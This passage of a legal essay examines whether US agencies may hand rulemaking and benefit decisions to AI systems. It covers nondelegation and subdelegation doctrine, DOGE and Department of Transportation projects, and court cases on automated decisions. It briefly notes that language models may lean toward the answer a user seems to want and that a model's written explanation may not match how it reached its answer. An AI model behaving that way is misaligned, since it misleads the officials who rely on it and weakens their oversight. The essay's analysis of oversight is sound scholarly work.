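In their 2017 argument, Coglianese and Lehr assumed that people would write the options. They thought algorithms could not write a rule's content from scratch, and that language software could at most fill in factual passages around human-written text.

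Language models have made that assumption outdated. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes several federal projects. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and quoted the department's general counsel as telling colleagues, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ." *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials there apparently believed AI could do "80% to 90%" of the work.

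Language models remove the stage of the OSHA example at which people had the most control. An official can ask a model for a rule that reduces injuries without undue cost and receive a complete draft before anyone has listed the alternatives or put a price on an injury. The model has an objective function in the sense that its developer trained it to predict text and then to produce answers that score well. But that function does not specify how to trade injuries against costs, and Congress did not choose it.

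A prompt also determines the outcome less firmly than an objective function does. *Some First Principles* points out that a model may answer the same question differently at different times, and may lean toward the conclusion the user seems to want. People do both too, since two commissioners can read "the public interest" differently and subordinates often tell their superiors what they want to hear. Still, the claim that using AI forces someone to state a precise goal is much weaker for language models than for the systems of 2017.

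### Whether it matters who carries out the statute

A simpler defense of these delegations does not rely on the objective function. Judges applying the intelligible-principle test look at what Congress wrote, regardless of who carries it out. A statute that gives a commissioner enough guidance therefore also gives enough to a commissioner who uses software, and better software cannot make up for a statute that gives too little. This defense fits the case law well and reaches the same result as Coglianese and Lehr for most statutes, but it also means that authorizing AI does not help a statute pass the test.

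Who receives the power matters to some extent. *Into the Multiverse* quotes the sentence from *J.W. Hampton* that created the test, which refers to a "person or body" that must conform to the principle, and software is neither. The private nondelegation doctrine also treats some recipients differently. The Congressional Research Service recounts, for example, that in 1940 the Court allowed coal producers to propose minimum prices because a federal commission had authority over them. Under Version A, though, Congress gives the power to the Minister and only specifies which tool to use. Whether the Minister may then leave the decision to the tool is a question of subdelegation.

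In a symposium summarized by Notice & Comment, Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude propose that courts examine an agency's use of AI more strictly when the agency is implementing a broad mandate. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments should never leave to algorithms, however capable. The core includes decisions that require moral judgment in context, such as, arguably, deciding whose hardship matters most. This is a theory of legitimate government, but the intelligible-principle cases contain no such rule.

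Caputo uses administrative law as a guide to how people should delegate to AI. The paper concerns the governance of AI itself, including decisions inside AI companies. Caputo concludes that a delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, that some matters may be unsuitable for delegation, and that procedure can partly make up for a supervisor's lack of expertise. Courts that cannot judge whether an agency's technical decision is correct can still require the agency to give its real reasons and consider the evidence. Caputo would have AI systems do the same and take public comments into account.

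One of Caputo's examples is the level of risk at which a company must evaluate an AI system comprehensively. Caputo suggests that an AI could research and propose this threshold if it had guidance resembling an intelligible principle, though an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the proposal. Elsewhere, Caputo suggests that humans should design critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI that does. These suggestions are compatible only if humans are substantially involved. Caputo is more willing to let AI decide where a company's safety testers should look for problems, because that is closer to an optimization task.

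Caputo therefore treats a stated goal as one safeguard among several. The paper also says researchers might come to understand an AI's reasons better than anyone can understand a human official's. If they did, Bell's objection about hidden criteria would be much weaker. Researchers have not yet achieved this, and a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

### Whether AI lets legislatures write the details themselves

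AI might also affect the doctrine by changing what legislatures can do. In *Mistretta*, the Supreme Court defended broad delegation on the ground that Congress could not do its job without it in a complex and increasingly technical society. If AI can draft the technical details of legislation for Congress, that defense becomes less convincing.

Sanders and Schneier (2025) come close to this argument in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. They predict that AI will help Congress write more detailed laws that leave the executive less discretion. They cite a study of federal laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that significant laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. A Congress that distrusts the President has a reason to write detailed laws, and AI can supply the expertise and labor. The Platte Institute's *Artificial intelligence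 could make lawmaking better* also argues that AI drafting could return power to legislators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Use AI to Identify Unnecessary Regulations* says that Congress must pass more detailed laws after *Loper Bright*, and recommends using AI to oversee regulations.

Neither Sanders and Schneier nor the Platte Institute concludes that courts should therefore allow less delegation, and two studies give good reasons to hesitate before doing so. Bull (2025), in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, examined the statutes behind major regulations from two separate years and argues that Congress has long been able to give agencies clear and detailed directions. If so, a lack of drafting capacity never fully explained vague laws. Walters and Ash (2023) found that court rulings against delegation had only a weak effect on how legislatures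 write statutes, which also suggests that vague laws have other causes.

Politics is a likely cause of vague legislation. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress has strong incentives to be vague and let someone else make the hard decisions, and the Platte Institute observes that vague bills attract broader support. A language model could turn Version A into something like Version B within minutes, but a majority would still have to agree that a family with children should come before a sick person who lives alone.

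Detailed text also does not prove that legislators made the decisions in it. In 2023 the members of a Brazilian city council passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulations require a human to draft legislation. A US court would look at the enacted text, so a detailed law written by AI would probably pass even a strict nondelegation test. But Gorsuch wants Congress to set limits partly so that its members have to defend them to voters, and members can hardly defend provisions they do not know about.

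### The housing statute under the current test

The questions that courts ask under the current test produce very different answers for the two versions of the housing statute.

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What do the words mean? | "Hardship" presumably means hardship related to housing, but nothing defines it | Most terms come with a number or a category, though "home" has no definition |
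| How much power does the recipient get? | One official distributes benefits of any size to any number of people | One official distributes fixed payments of up to 600 million a year |
| What is the policy? | To reduce hardship | To help people without a home first, then people facing eviction, then others with high rents |
| What are the boundaries? | Support must concern housing | Eligibility, order of priority, permitted data and budget |
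| Could a court check compliance? | Only in extreme cases | In almost every case |

Version B easily passes the intelligible-principle test. It is more specific than most statutes the Court has upheld, and the AI system may apply only criteria that the legislature wrote.

Version A would probably pass too, but with more difficulty. The Court has "almost never felt qualified to second-guess Congress" about how much policy judgment lawmakers may leave to others, a line that *Nondelegation After Loper Bright* (Keane, 2026) quotes critically. The statute covers a single field and hands out benefits instead of restricting what people may do. Its lack of a budget matters less because the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money before it is spent, and an appropriation would normally set a ceiling. Judges could also read "hardship" narrowly, much as they did with "public interest" in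 the broadcasting case.

The challengers' best argument would come from *Consumers' Research*. Kagan upheld the phone charge because the statute identified the beneficiaries and set conditions for the services. Version A does neither, and it has no other provisions from which a court could infer the missing limits. The instruction to use an AI system would not help the government, because it does not specify what the system should count as hardship. The ministry would have to decide that later, and under *Whitman* its decision could not cure the statute's defect.

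### The housing statute under Gorsuch's test

Version B would also pass the stricter test from Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*. The legislature decided who should get help and in what order. The Minister finds facts, such as a household's income or the existence of a court order, and fills in details, such as whether a relative's floor counts as a home.

Version A would probably fail the test if the test applied to it. The statute leaves the Minister to decide whether to help the people most likely to die or those most likely to keep a tenancy, which is a policy judgment. It is less certain that the test would apply, because Gorsuch wrote in *Gundy* that Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct, and a law that only distributes money arguably doesn't regulate anyone's conduct.

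Version A differs from the tariff law in *J.W. Hampton*, under which the President only compared production costs. Those costs can be expressed in a single unit, whereas nobody can add up hardship without first deciding how an eviction compares with an illness. The comparison with *J.W. Hampton* therefore would not support a government argument that Congress made the policy decision when it chose to reduce hardship, and that the software merely finds the allocation that does this best.

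Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that defines hardship as the number of nights an applicant would otherwise spend without a home over the next year. The statute would then contain the objective function, as Coglianese and Lehr expected, and Congress would have made the central policy choice itself. The software's task would look much more like finding facts. Even then, the government would have to persuade a court that a forecast counts as a fact, because the production costs in the tariff case already existed when the President compared them, and an applicant's future nights without a home do not.

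## Whether a US agency may pass its power to an AI system

Congress gives power by statute to someone in particular, usually "the Secretary" of a department or "the Administrator" of an agency, and few of these statutes mention AI. An official who wants software to make the decisions therefore has to argue that Congress implicitly allowed it. The law of subdelegation determines when that argument succeeds.

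### Subordinates and outsiders

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a dispute about local telephone competition. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established phone companies to let new competitors use parts of their networks. The FCC had to decide which parts, and to consider whether lack of access would impair the competitors' service. After courts rejected its first two attempts to define "impair", the FCC provisionally found that competitors everywhere needed the established companies' switches, but it let state utility commissions reach a different conclusion for particular markets.

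The court struck this arrangement down. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that officials may hand decisions to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may hand them to outsiders only if Congress has affirmatively allowed it. The stricter rule covers state governments as well as private companies. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, gives the example of a statute that empowers the Attorney General to make a decision. The Attorney General may normally leave that decision to a deputy, but not to anyone outside the Justice Department. The FCC pointed out that the 1996 Act did not forbid it to involve the states, but Williams replied that Congress does not grant a power by failing to prohibit it.

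He gave two reasons for distrusting outsiders. The agency is clearly responsible for what its subordinates decide, but an outsider's involvement blurs that responsibility. Outsiders may also pursue aims that differ from the agency's and the statute's. Stephenson adds that an agency caught between two powerful lobbies may have a political motive, since it may be glad to leave the decision to someone else.

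Outsiders can still help in three ways, because in each of them the agency keeps the decision:

- An agency can make its approval depend on someone else's. The superintendent of a national seashore, for example, could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighboring town.
- It can have a contractor collect facts, such as the results of inspections at treatment centers, and then decide for itself which centers to certify.
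- It can ask for advice.

The FCC described the states' work as fact-finding. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the states were defining the markets and applying the legal standard to them. It also warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" others' decisions and call them advice, and that a vague right of final review does not make the delegation lawful. Companies could ask the FCC to reconsider a state's decision, but the FCC had not committed to answering.

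### What the named official must do

A series of cases about livestock markets concerns the duties of the official whom a statute names as decision-maker. The Packers and Stockyards Act let the Secretary of Agriculture cap the fees of firms that sold livestock on commission, but only after a "full hearing". Some of these firms complained that the Secretary had signed an order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order was invalid without a hearing, and that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could still collect, sift and analyze the evidence. In a second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court voided the order because the Secretary had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had argued the government's side, and the firms had never had a chance to respond to them.

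This duty is hard to enforce. In a 1941 *Morgan* decision, the Court said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their work properly. So if an official in a case like *Morgan* breaks the law by signing an AI system's findings unread, the people affected will seldom be able to prove it. The *Morgan* cases also concerned a trial-like hearing, and courts require less of officials who write general rules.

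### Private companies

The Constitution adds its own limit if the outsider is private. The law in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people with the power often had interests opposed to those of the businesses they regulated. Congress rewrote the law so that producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

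*FCC v. Consumers' Research* extended the 1940 ruling to the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a nonprofit that helps run the phone-subsidy fund. The FCC appoints USAC's board and approves its budget. USAC may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear. It prepares the quarterly forecasts of revenue and expenses, which the FCC can revise before it sets the charge.

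The challengers objected that the FCC hardly ever revised USAC's figures. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the frequency of revisions did not matter legally, because the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Justice Kagan added that a high approval rate is ambiguous. It could mean that the FCC was not paying attention, but also that USAC had discussed its figures with the FCC beforehand, or that the FCC's rules left little to disagree about.

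*Consumers' Research* is more lenient than the 2004 warning against rubber-stamping in *U.S. Telecom*. The two are compatible because *Consumers' Research* concerned the Constitution and *U.S. Telecom* concerned what a statute allows, but a government lawyer defending an AI-written rule would quote Kagan's phrase. The best reply is that USAC had to refer every open question to the FCC, whereas a language model asked to draft a rule will usually fill the gaps itself, and the official who reads the draft may not notice that it did.

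The private nondelegation doctrine is unsettled. In a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned whether it is viable at all, according to the law firm Venable (2025). The appeals courts disagree about how much supervision it requires. Congress has authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Fifth Circuit found the enforcement powers unconstitutional. The Authority could investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC, and its penalties took effect at once unless an official suspended them. The court thought review at the "tail-end" came too late. The Sixth Circuit thought the possibility of review was enough, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring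 the Authority to ask first. Petitions from both cases were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026.

That disagreement matters for automation because many automated systems are designed so that the software decides immediately and a person looks at the case only if someone appeals.

### Private delegate, subordinate or tool

It is unclear which of these rules covers an AI model. The Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Gemini, which Google trains and updates. Google is a private company. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because Congress created it for public purposes and the government controls its board, but none of that is true of Google. However, Google only supplies software that produces a draft when an official asks for one, and does not issue the regulations itself.

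Coglianese and Lehr give three reasons why courts should not treat machine learning like the coal producers in *Carter Coal*. The first is that an algorithm has no self-interest. It optimizes whatever goal officials give it, so the conflict of interest in that case does not arise.

The company that supplies the algorithm does have interests, though. The Department of Transportation regulates driverless cars, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo, which operates them. There is no sign that Google has tilted Gemini's answers in Waymo's favor, but the department would struggle to find out if it had, because a language model's behavior depends on many training decisions that no official made or saw.

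Their second reason is that people keep control. Officials specify the algorithm, and they can reject its choice, change its settings or "pull the plug". If someone has to sign a rule before it takes effect, the arrangement looks much like *Sunshine Anthracite*. Coglianese and Lehr concede that some systems would act too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. Officials could then only correct mistakes afterwards, and it might sometimes be reasonable to demand more oversight than that, as the Fifth Circuit did for the horseracing authority.

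Control also depends on who can change the software. If a supplier updates a model, the same prompt may favor different applicants the next day. The supplier can thus change the agency's policy without any official deciding to, and perhaps without either the supplier or the agency realizing it. An agency can prevent this by keeping a fixed version of the model and testing each replacement before switching to it.

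The third reason is that algorithms are measuring instruments. Food inspectors who use a thermometer to find the right temperature for storing fish delegate nothing to it. The court in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004) applied similar reasoning to audience figures from Arbitron, a private company. Coglianese and Lehr extend the comparison even to a program that takes the highest-scoring rule from those officials have supplied and immediately issues it.

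*U.S. Telecom* is the strongest authority against this argument. The FCC made a similar argument in that case, calling the states' work fact-finding, and lost. Arbitron estimated how many people listened to a station, which another company could have checked with its own survey. The states had to decide what counted as a market and how serious a disadvantage had to be before it "impaired" a competitor. Deciding which family suffers the greatest "hardship" is much more like the states' task than Arbitron's. The comparison with a thermometer works if officials have defined hardship so fully that only a quantity remains to be measured, which is the situation Coglianese and Lehr had in mind.

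They also relied on *Chevron*, writing in 2017 that it was hard to see how a court could reject an agency's decision to use machine learning as an unreasonable reading of its statute. *Loper Bright* has since overruled *Chevron*, so they can no longer rely on it. Even under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit had refused to defer to an agency on whether it could delegate to outsiders, because a statute's silence about outsiders does not make it ambiguous.

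A model might instead count as a subordinate. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* compares language models to law clerks and junior attorneys, whose work a manager has to review. This is sensible advice for managers, but the comparison is weaker as a legal argument. The presumption that allows delegation to subordinates covers federal agencies and officers, who can lose their jobs for disobeying, while a model has no job or professional reputation to lose.

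In 2001, David Barron and Elena Kagan, both then law professors, proposed that courts defer more to legal interpretations that an agency's leaders had personally adopted than to those of junior staff. Coglianese and Lehr usefully suggest that, by the same logic, courts might examine an algorithm more strictly if only junior staff had chosen its goal. Courts no longer give agencies *Chevron* deference, but they could still consider the seniority of whoever made the important choices.

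No single label fits every AI system, so courts would do better to ask what each one decides. A program that calculates what share of a family's income goes to rent is a tool, whoever built it. If officials adopt written criteria and a model sorts applications under them, the model does work that a junior employee could do. But if the criteria come from how a supplier trained the model, the agency has handed a policy choice to an outsider, even if the software runs on the agency's own computers.

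### The Appointments Clause

A challenger could also rely on the Constitution's rules about who may hold office. Anyone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law is an "officer". By default, the President appoints officers with the Senate's consent. The purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to make those who carry out the law accountable to elected officials.

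*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, who could cancel patents the government had granted. The Secretary of Commerce appointed them, and no superior in the executive branch could overturn their decisions. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that officials appointed in this way could not have such final authority. As a remedy, the Court let the director of the patent office, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, review the judges' decisions, but it said the director need not review every one.

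Nobody can appoint a program to an office. If an agency treated a program's results as final and no properly appointed official could change them, a challenger could argue that the arrangement was worse than the one in *Arthrex*, where the judges at least held appointments. The agency would answer that the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to software, because software holds no office, and that the official who deployed the program made all of its decisions. That answer is convincing only if the official can still reverse those decisions. A right to intervene would probably satisfy *Arthrex*, even if the official rarely used it.

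### AI in federal rulemaking

Agencies are already testing these limits, mainly in writing and repealing regulations. The most ambitious plan was the 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE expected to save 93 percent of the working hours. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated repeal proposal and 0.01 seconds of review for each public comment. The expected large-scale repeals had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote in February 2026.

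DOGE associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development also built a tool called SweetREX, which identifies passages in regulations that no statute requires and speeds up their revision. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the tool was still in development in August 2025, with a plan to spread it to other agencies. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The government has disclosed little else about SweetREX, and the legal group Democracy Forward sued four agencies for records in October 2025. The case was unresolved in May 2026. Also in October 2025, a student-rights group sued the Department of Education because the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments.

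The Department of Transportation's general counsel said that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. The goal was to send proposed rules to the White House for review within 30 days. According to Skerry, one employee expected that the staff who now write rules would only proofread them. Other projects are more modest, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to sort public comments with AI, which the agency says people must still supervise. Even DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies need human lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after the AI has finished.

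Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules connected with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But a challenger first has to know that an agency used AI. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that nobody can reliably detect AI-written text. Prompts and early drafts might reveal its use, if the agency has kept them. According to Graham's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), the National Archives decided in August 2026 that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record.

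### When a signature is a decision

Suppose that a model chooses a policy, writes the justification and answers the public's comments, and an official then signs the result. Ascher and Lewis argue that this would probably violate the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. They derive four minimum standards from it and from related case law:

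- **Method.** Officials must explain how they chose, prompted and checked the model, and why they consider its results reliable.
- **Reasons.** Officials must think the problem through and disclose the grounds on which they actually acted.
- **Comments.** Officials must consider the significant objections that the public has raised. A badly skewed summary may not be enough.
- **Openness.** Officials must be willing to change their minds, whereas a model may be unable to question the premises of its prompt.

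The standard on method has the firmest basis, because courts have long required agencies to defend the assumptions in their mathematical models. When reviewing such a model, the D.C. Circuit insisted that responsibility for the policy remain with "the agency rather than the computer". The standard on openness is the weakest, because courts disqualify an official only for an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved that. An official can also reconsider a question even if the model could not.

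An official's signature on a decision they have not read would probably satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine and the Appointments Clause, since both concern who has the power to decide. It would probably not satisfy the APA, which also covers how the official used that power. *Morgan* imposes a similar duty where a statute requires a hearing.

Evidence from Polish job centers gives some support to Kagan's caution about approval rates. From 2014, the centers used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a person's group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties organization, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This low rate suggests that the software was making the decisions, but we cannot tell from it whether staff agreed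 with the program or had no time to disagree.

Frequent overrides are not in themselves a good sign either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were. When overriding, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Requiring officials to disagree with the software more often would therefore make many decisions worse.

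It makes more sense to examine the conditions under which an official signs. *Some First Principles* proposes that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review, and that reviewers see the prompts as well as the answers. Agencies should also avoid tasks where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule complies with one particular judgment, but can hardly check that it complies with every relevant precedent. AI summaries of public comments are also hard to check, because someone may have to read every comment to find out whether the summary missed anything. An agency could test the model on comments from an old rulemaking and compare the result with what its staff wrote at the time.

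Courts could look for the same things without asking officials what they were thinking. They could check how many decisions each reviewer handles, whether the reviewer has access to the evidence and whether the reviewer has authority to change the outcome. This information would have to come from the agency's files, so courts could check it only if agencies keep and disclose the relevant records.

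### The housing statute

Both versions of the invented housing statute mention AI, so the Minister has the kind of explicit authorization that the FCC lacked in 2004. But it is unclear whether permission to use an AI system includes permission to let its supplier make policy. Under Version A, the ministry might give a commercial model the statute's single sentence and a stack of applications, and the Minister might sign the list it returns. The government would cite *Consumers' Research*, because nobody gets money without the Minister's approval. Challengers would reply that USAC worked within detailed FCC rules, whereas here the model decided what hardship means.

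The ministry could largely answer that objection by defining hardship in a regulation before it used the model. The Minister would then have made the policy choice, and the software would apply it. This would help with the subdelegation objection but not with the obstacle that *Whitman* poses for Version A.

Version B raises fewer problems. The software applies criteria that the legislature wrote, and an official decides the case afresh if an applicant asks. To be safe under *Arthrex*, the scheme should let the Minister overrule that official. The ministry could even have someone check every award. At DOGE's 12 minutes each, 100,000 awards would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Twelve minutes is probably enough to compare a family's income and address with official records, though it is much too short for judging whether to repeal a safety regulation.

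Unlike both versions, most real statutes do not mention AI. If Version B lacked section 5, the Minister could probably still use a program to apply the criteria, much as an official may use a calculator. If Version A said only "The Minister shall allocate housing support so as best to reduce hardship", a court would have to decide whether a Minister who signed the model's list had allocated the support.

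## How US courts have treated automated decisions

In the best-known US cases about automated decisions, courts ruled on questions such as whether the public had notice of the method or whether the people affected could challenge the result. None of these rulings struck down an automated decision as an unconstitutional delegation, though a lesser-known trial court ruling may have done so.

| Place | What the software did | Legal ground | Result |
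|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Set hours of home care | Lack of public notice | State had to adopt the algorithm as a rule |
| Idaho | Set care budgets | Due process | State agreed to replace the software |
| Houston | Scored teachers | Due process | School district settled |
| Michigan | Accused benefit recipients of fraud | Due process | State paid compensation |
| Wisconsin | Predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending | Due process | Court upheld the sentence |
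| Federal grants | Labeled humanities projects as related to diversity | No statutory authority, free speech, equal protection | Court voided the terminations |

### Choosing an algorithm as making a rule

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had previously made these assessments. The people who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order stopping the cuts for them.

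In his final ruling in May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the new method, which it was using in a program for about 8,800 people, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports. He barred the department from allocating hours by algorithm until it adopted a rule under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The ruling did not depend on whether the algorithm was accurate. It treated choosing an algorithm as rulemaking. A formula that sets everyone's hours has the same effect as a regulation, so the public should be able to read it and comment on it before it is used.

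But the department could then adopt the same formula properly. Within days it had an emergency rule before a committee of legislators, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance". The state supreme court reversed that finding 5–2 because the emergency rule did not violate the express terms of the order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). An agency can therefore fix a lack of notice by itself, although under *Whitman* it could not fix a statute that delegates too much.

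Which algorithms count as rules is also unclear. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a federal agency that binds its caseworkers to an algorithm must invite public comment or may call the algorithm internal guidance, which is easier to change and requires no published documentation. Self-learning systems make the problem harder because, if the original criteria were a rule, a system that changes them may be making a new one. The agency would then have to consult the public again or stop the system from learning.

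### Due process when the software is wrong

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually requires notice, reasons and a fair chance to object. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles someone to it. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government.

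*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied this test to software that set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding and mobility. The software then calculated

$$\text{budget} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_k ,$$

where $b_0$ is a starting amount, $x_k$ records the assessor's answer about need $k$, and $b_k$ is the sum of money attached to that answer. One plaintiff started with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

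The formula was simple, but the data behind it were poor. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with. One of the faulty records showed a budget of $24 million. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the 2016 ruling in the case, Winmill noted that state officials expected the software to produce inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of participants. The state had never checked how many people this affected. When it still let staff reconsider budgets, they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to request a review, but it suggests that human review was correcting many mistakes.

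The appeals process did not make up for these errors. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a standard the Idaho legislature adopted in 2011 without defining it. The department had not defined it either, so a program manager relied on personal judgment. Winmill ordered the department to write down what the phrase meant and what evidence would satisfy it.

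That order is the part of the case closest to the problem of delegation. "Health and safety" would almost certainly pass the intelligible-principle test, because the Supreme Court accepted "requisite to protect the public health" in *Whitman*. Due process required more precision than the nondelegation doctrine would have, but it allowed the agency to supply that precision. Due process therefore protects people from unpredictable decisions without requiring the legislature to decide anything.

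Participants also had trouble proving mistakes because the state would not let them use the assessment booklet at hearings. Its publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. Winmill ruled that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed this concern, and that a protective order could limit any harm to the publisher.

The state settled and promised to build a new tool. The publisher of the tool it chose refused to let participants see the manual, and in 2023 a magistrate judge held that this secrecy "defies logic" and conflicts with due process, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025, nine years after the original ruling, the court held the state in contempt because it still had no replacement (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). In the meantime, participants could keep their budget from an older system if it was higher.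 The delay fits Haim's argument that judges are poorly placed to fix a whole system because they see agencies only occasionally and through individual complaints.

Secrecy was also the main issue in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The company treated its source code as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. A federal judge rejected the claim that the scores were too irrational to use, but allowed the due-process claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The district could not verify the scores either, so it was relying on the company's judgment without being able to check it,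 but the teachers did not need to call this a delegation to win the settlement.

The Michigan cases involved the most extreme delegation. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in benefit records. It sent questionnaires to the people concerned, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they did not reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud and impose heavy penalties without human involvement. Mismatched records may show that someone was overpaid, but not that they lied. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

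In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed due-process claims against state officials to proceed. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's supreme court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Both courts focused on notice and the chance to respond, and neither had to decide whether an agency may let software judge someone's honesty. MiDAS might therefore have survived these challenges if the state had given people proper notice and a real hearing before taking their money.

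Version A of the invented housing statute, the vaguer one, would give applicants less procedural protection as well as less guidance about who should get help. It promises no particular household anything, so a rejected applicant might have no property interest for due process to protect. Under Version B, a homeless family that met every condition could argue that the law entitled it to support as long as the budget lasted.

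### When a human keeps the decision

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed an algorithm to influence a prison sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had seen scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis argued that he could not test the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on data about groups denied him an individualized sentence. The court upheld the sentence because the scores had not been the "determinative factor" (quoted in Coglianese and Lai). It also required future reports with such scores to include written warnings about the scores' limits.

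*Loomis* thus depends on a human making the decision, which is hard to check. A judge can sincerely say that the other evidence supported the same sentence, but nobody can test this by rerunning the case without the score. The ruling also gives a government good reason to describe its software's output as advice, even if officials always follow it.

### The humanities grants: who decided

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge in New York checked such a description against internal emails and sworn testimony (McMahon, 2026). The federal government had terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, in April 2025. Congress had given authority over these grants to the NEH's chairperson, who must normally hear from an expert council before awarding them. In May 2026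 the judge ruled that employees of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, had made the termination decisions instead of the chairperson.

One of them, Justin Fox, had pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) for the model and did not know how it interpreted the term. The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox put these answers into the lists of grants to cancel.

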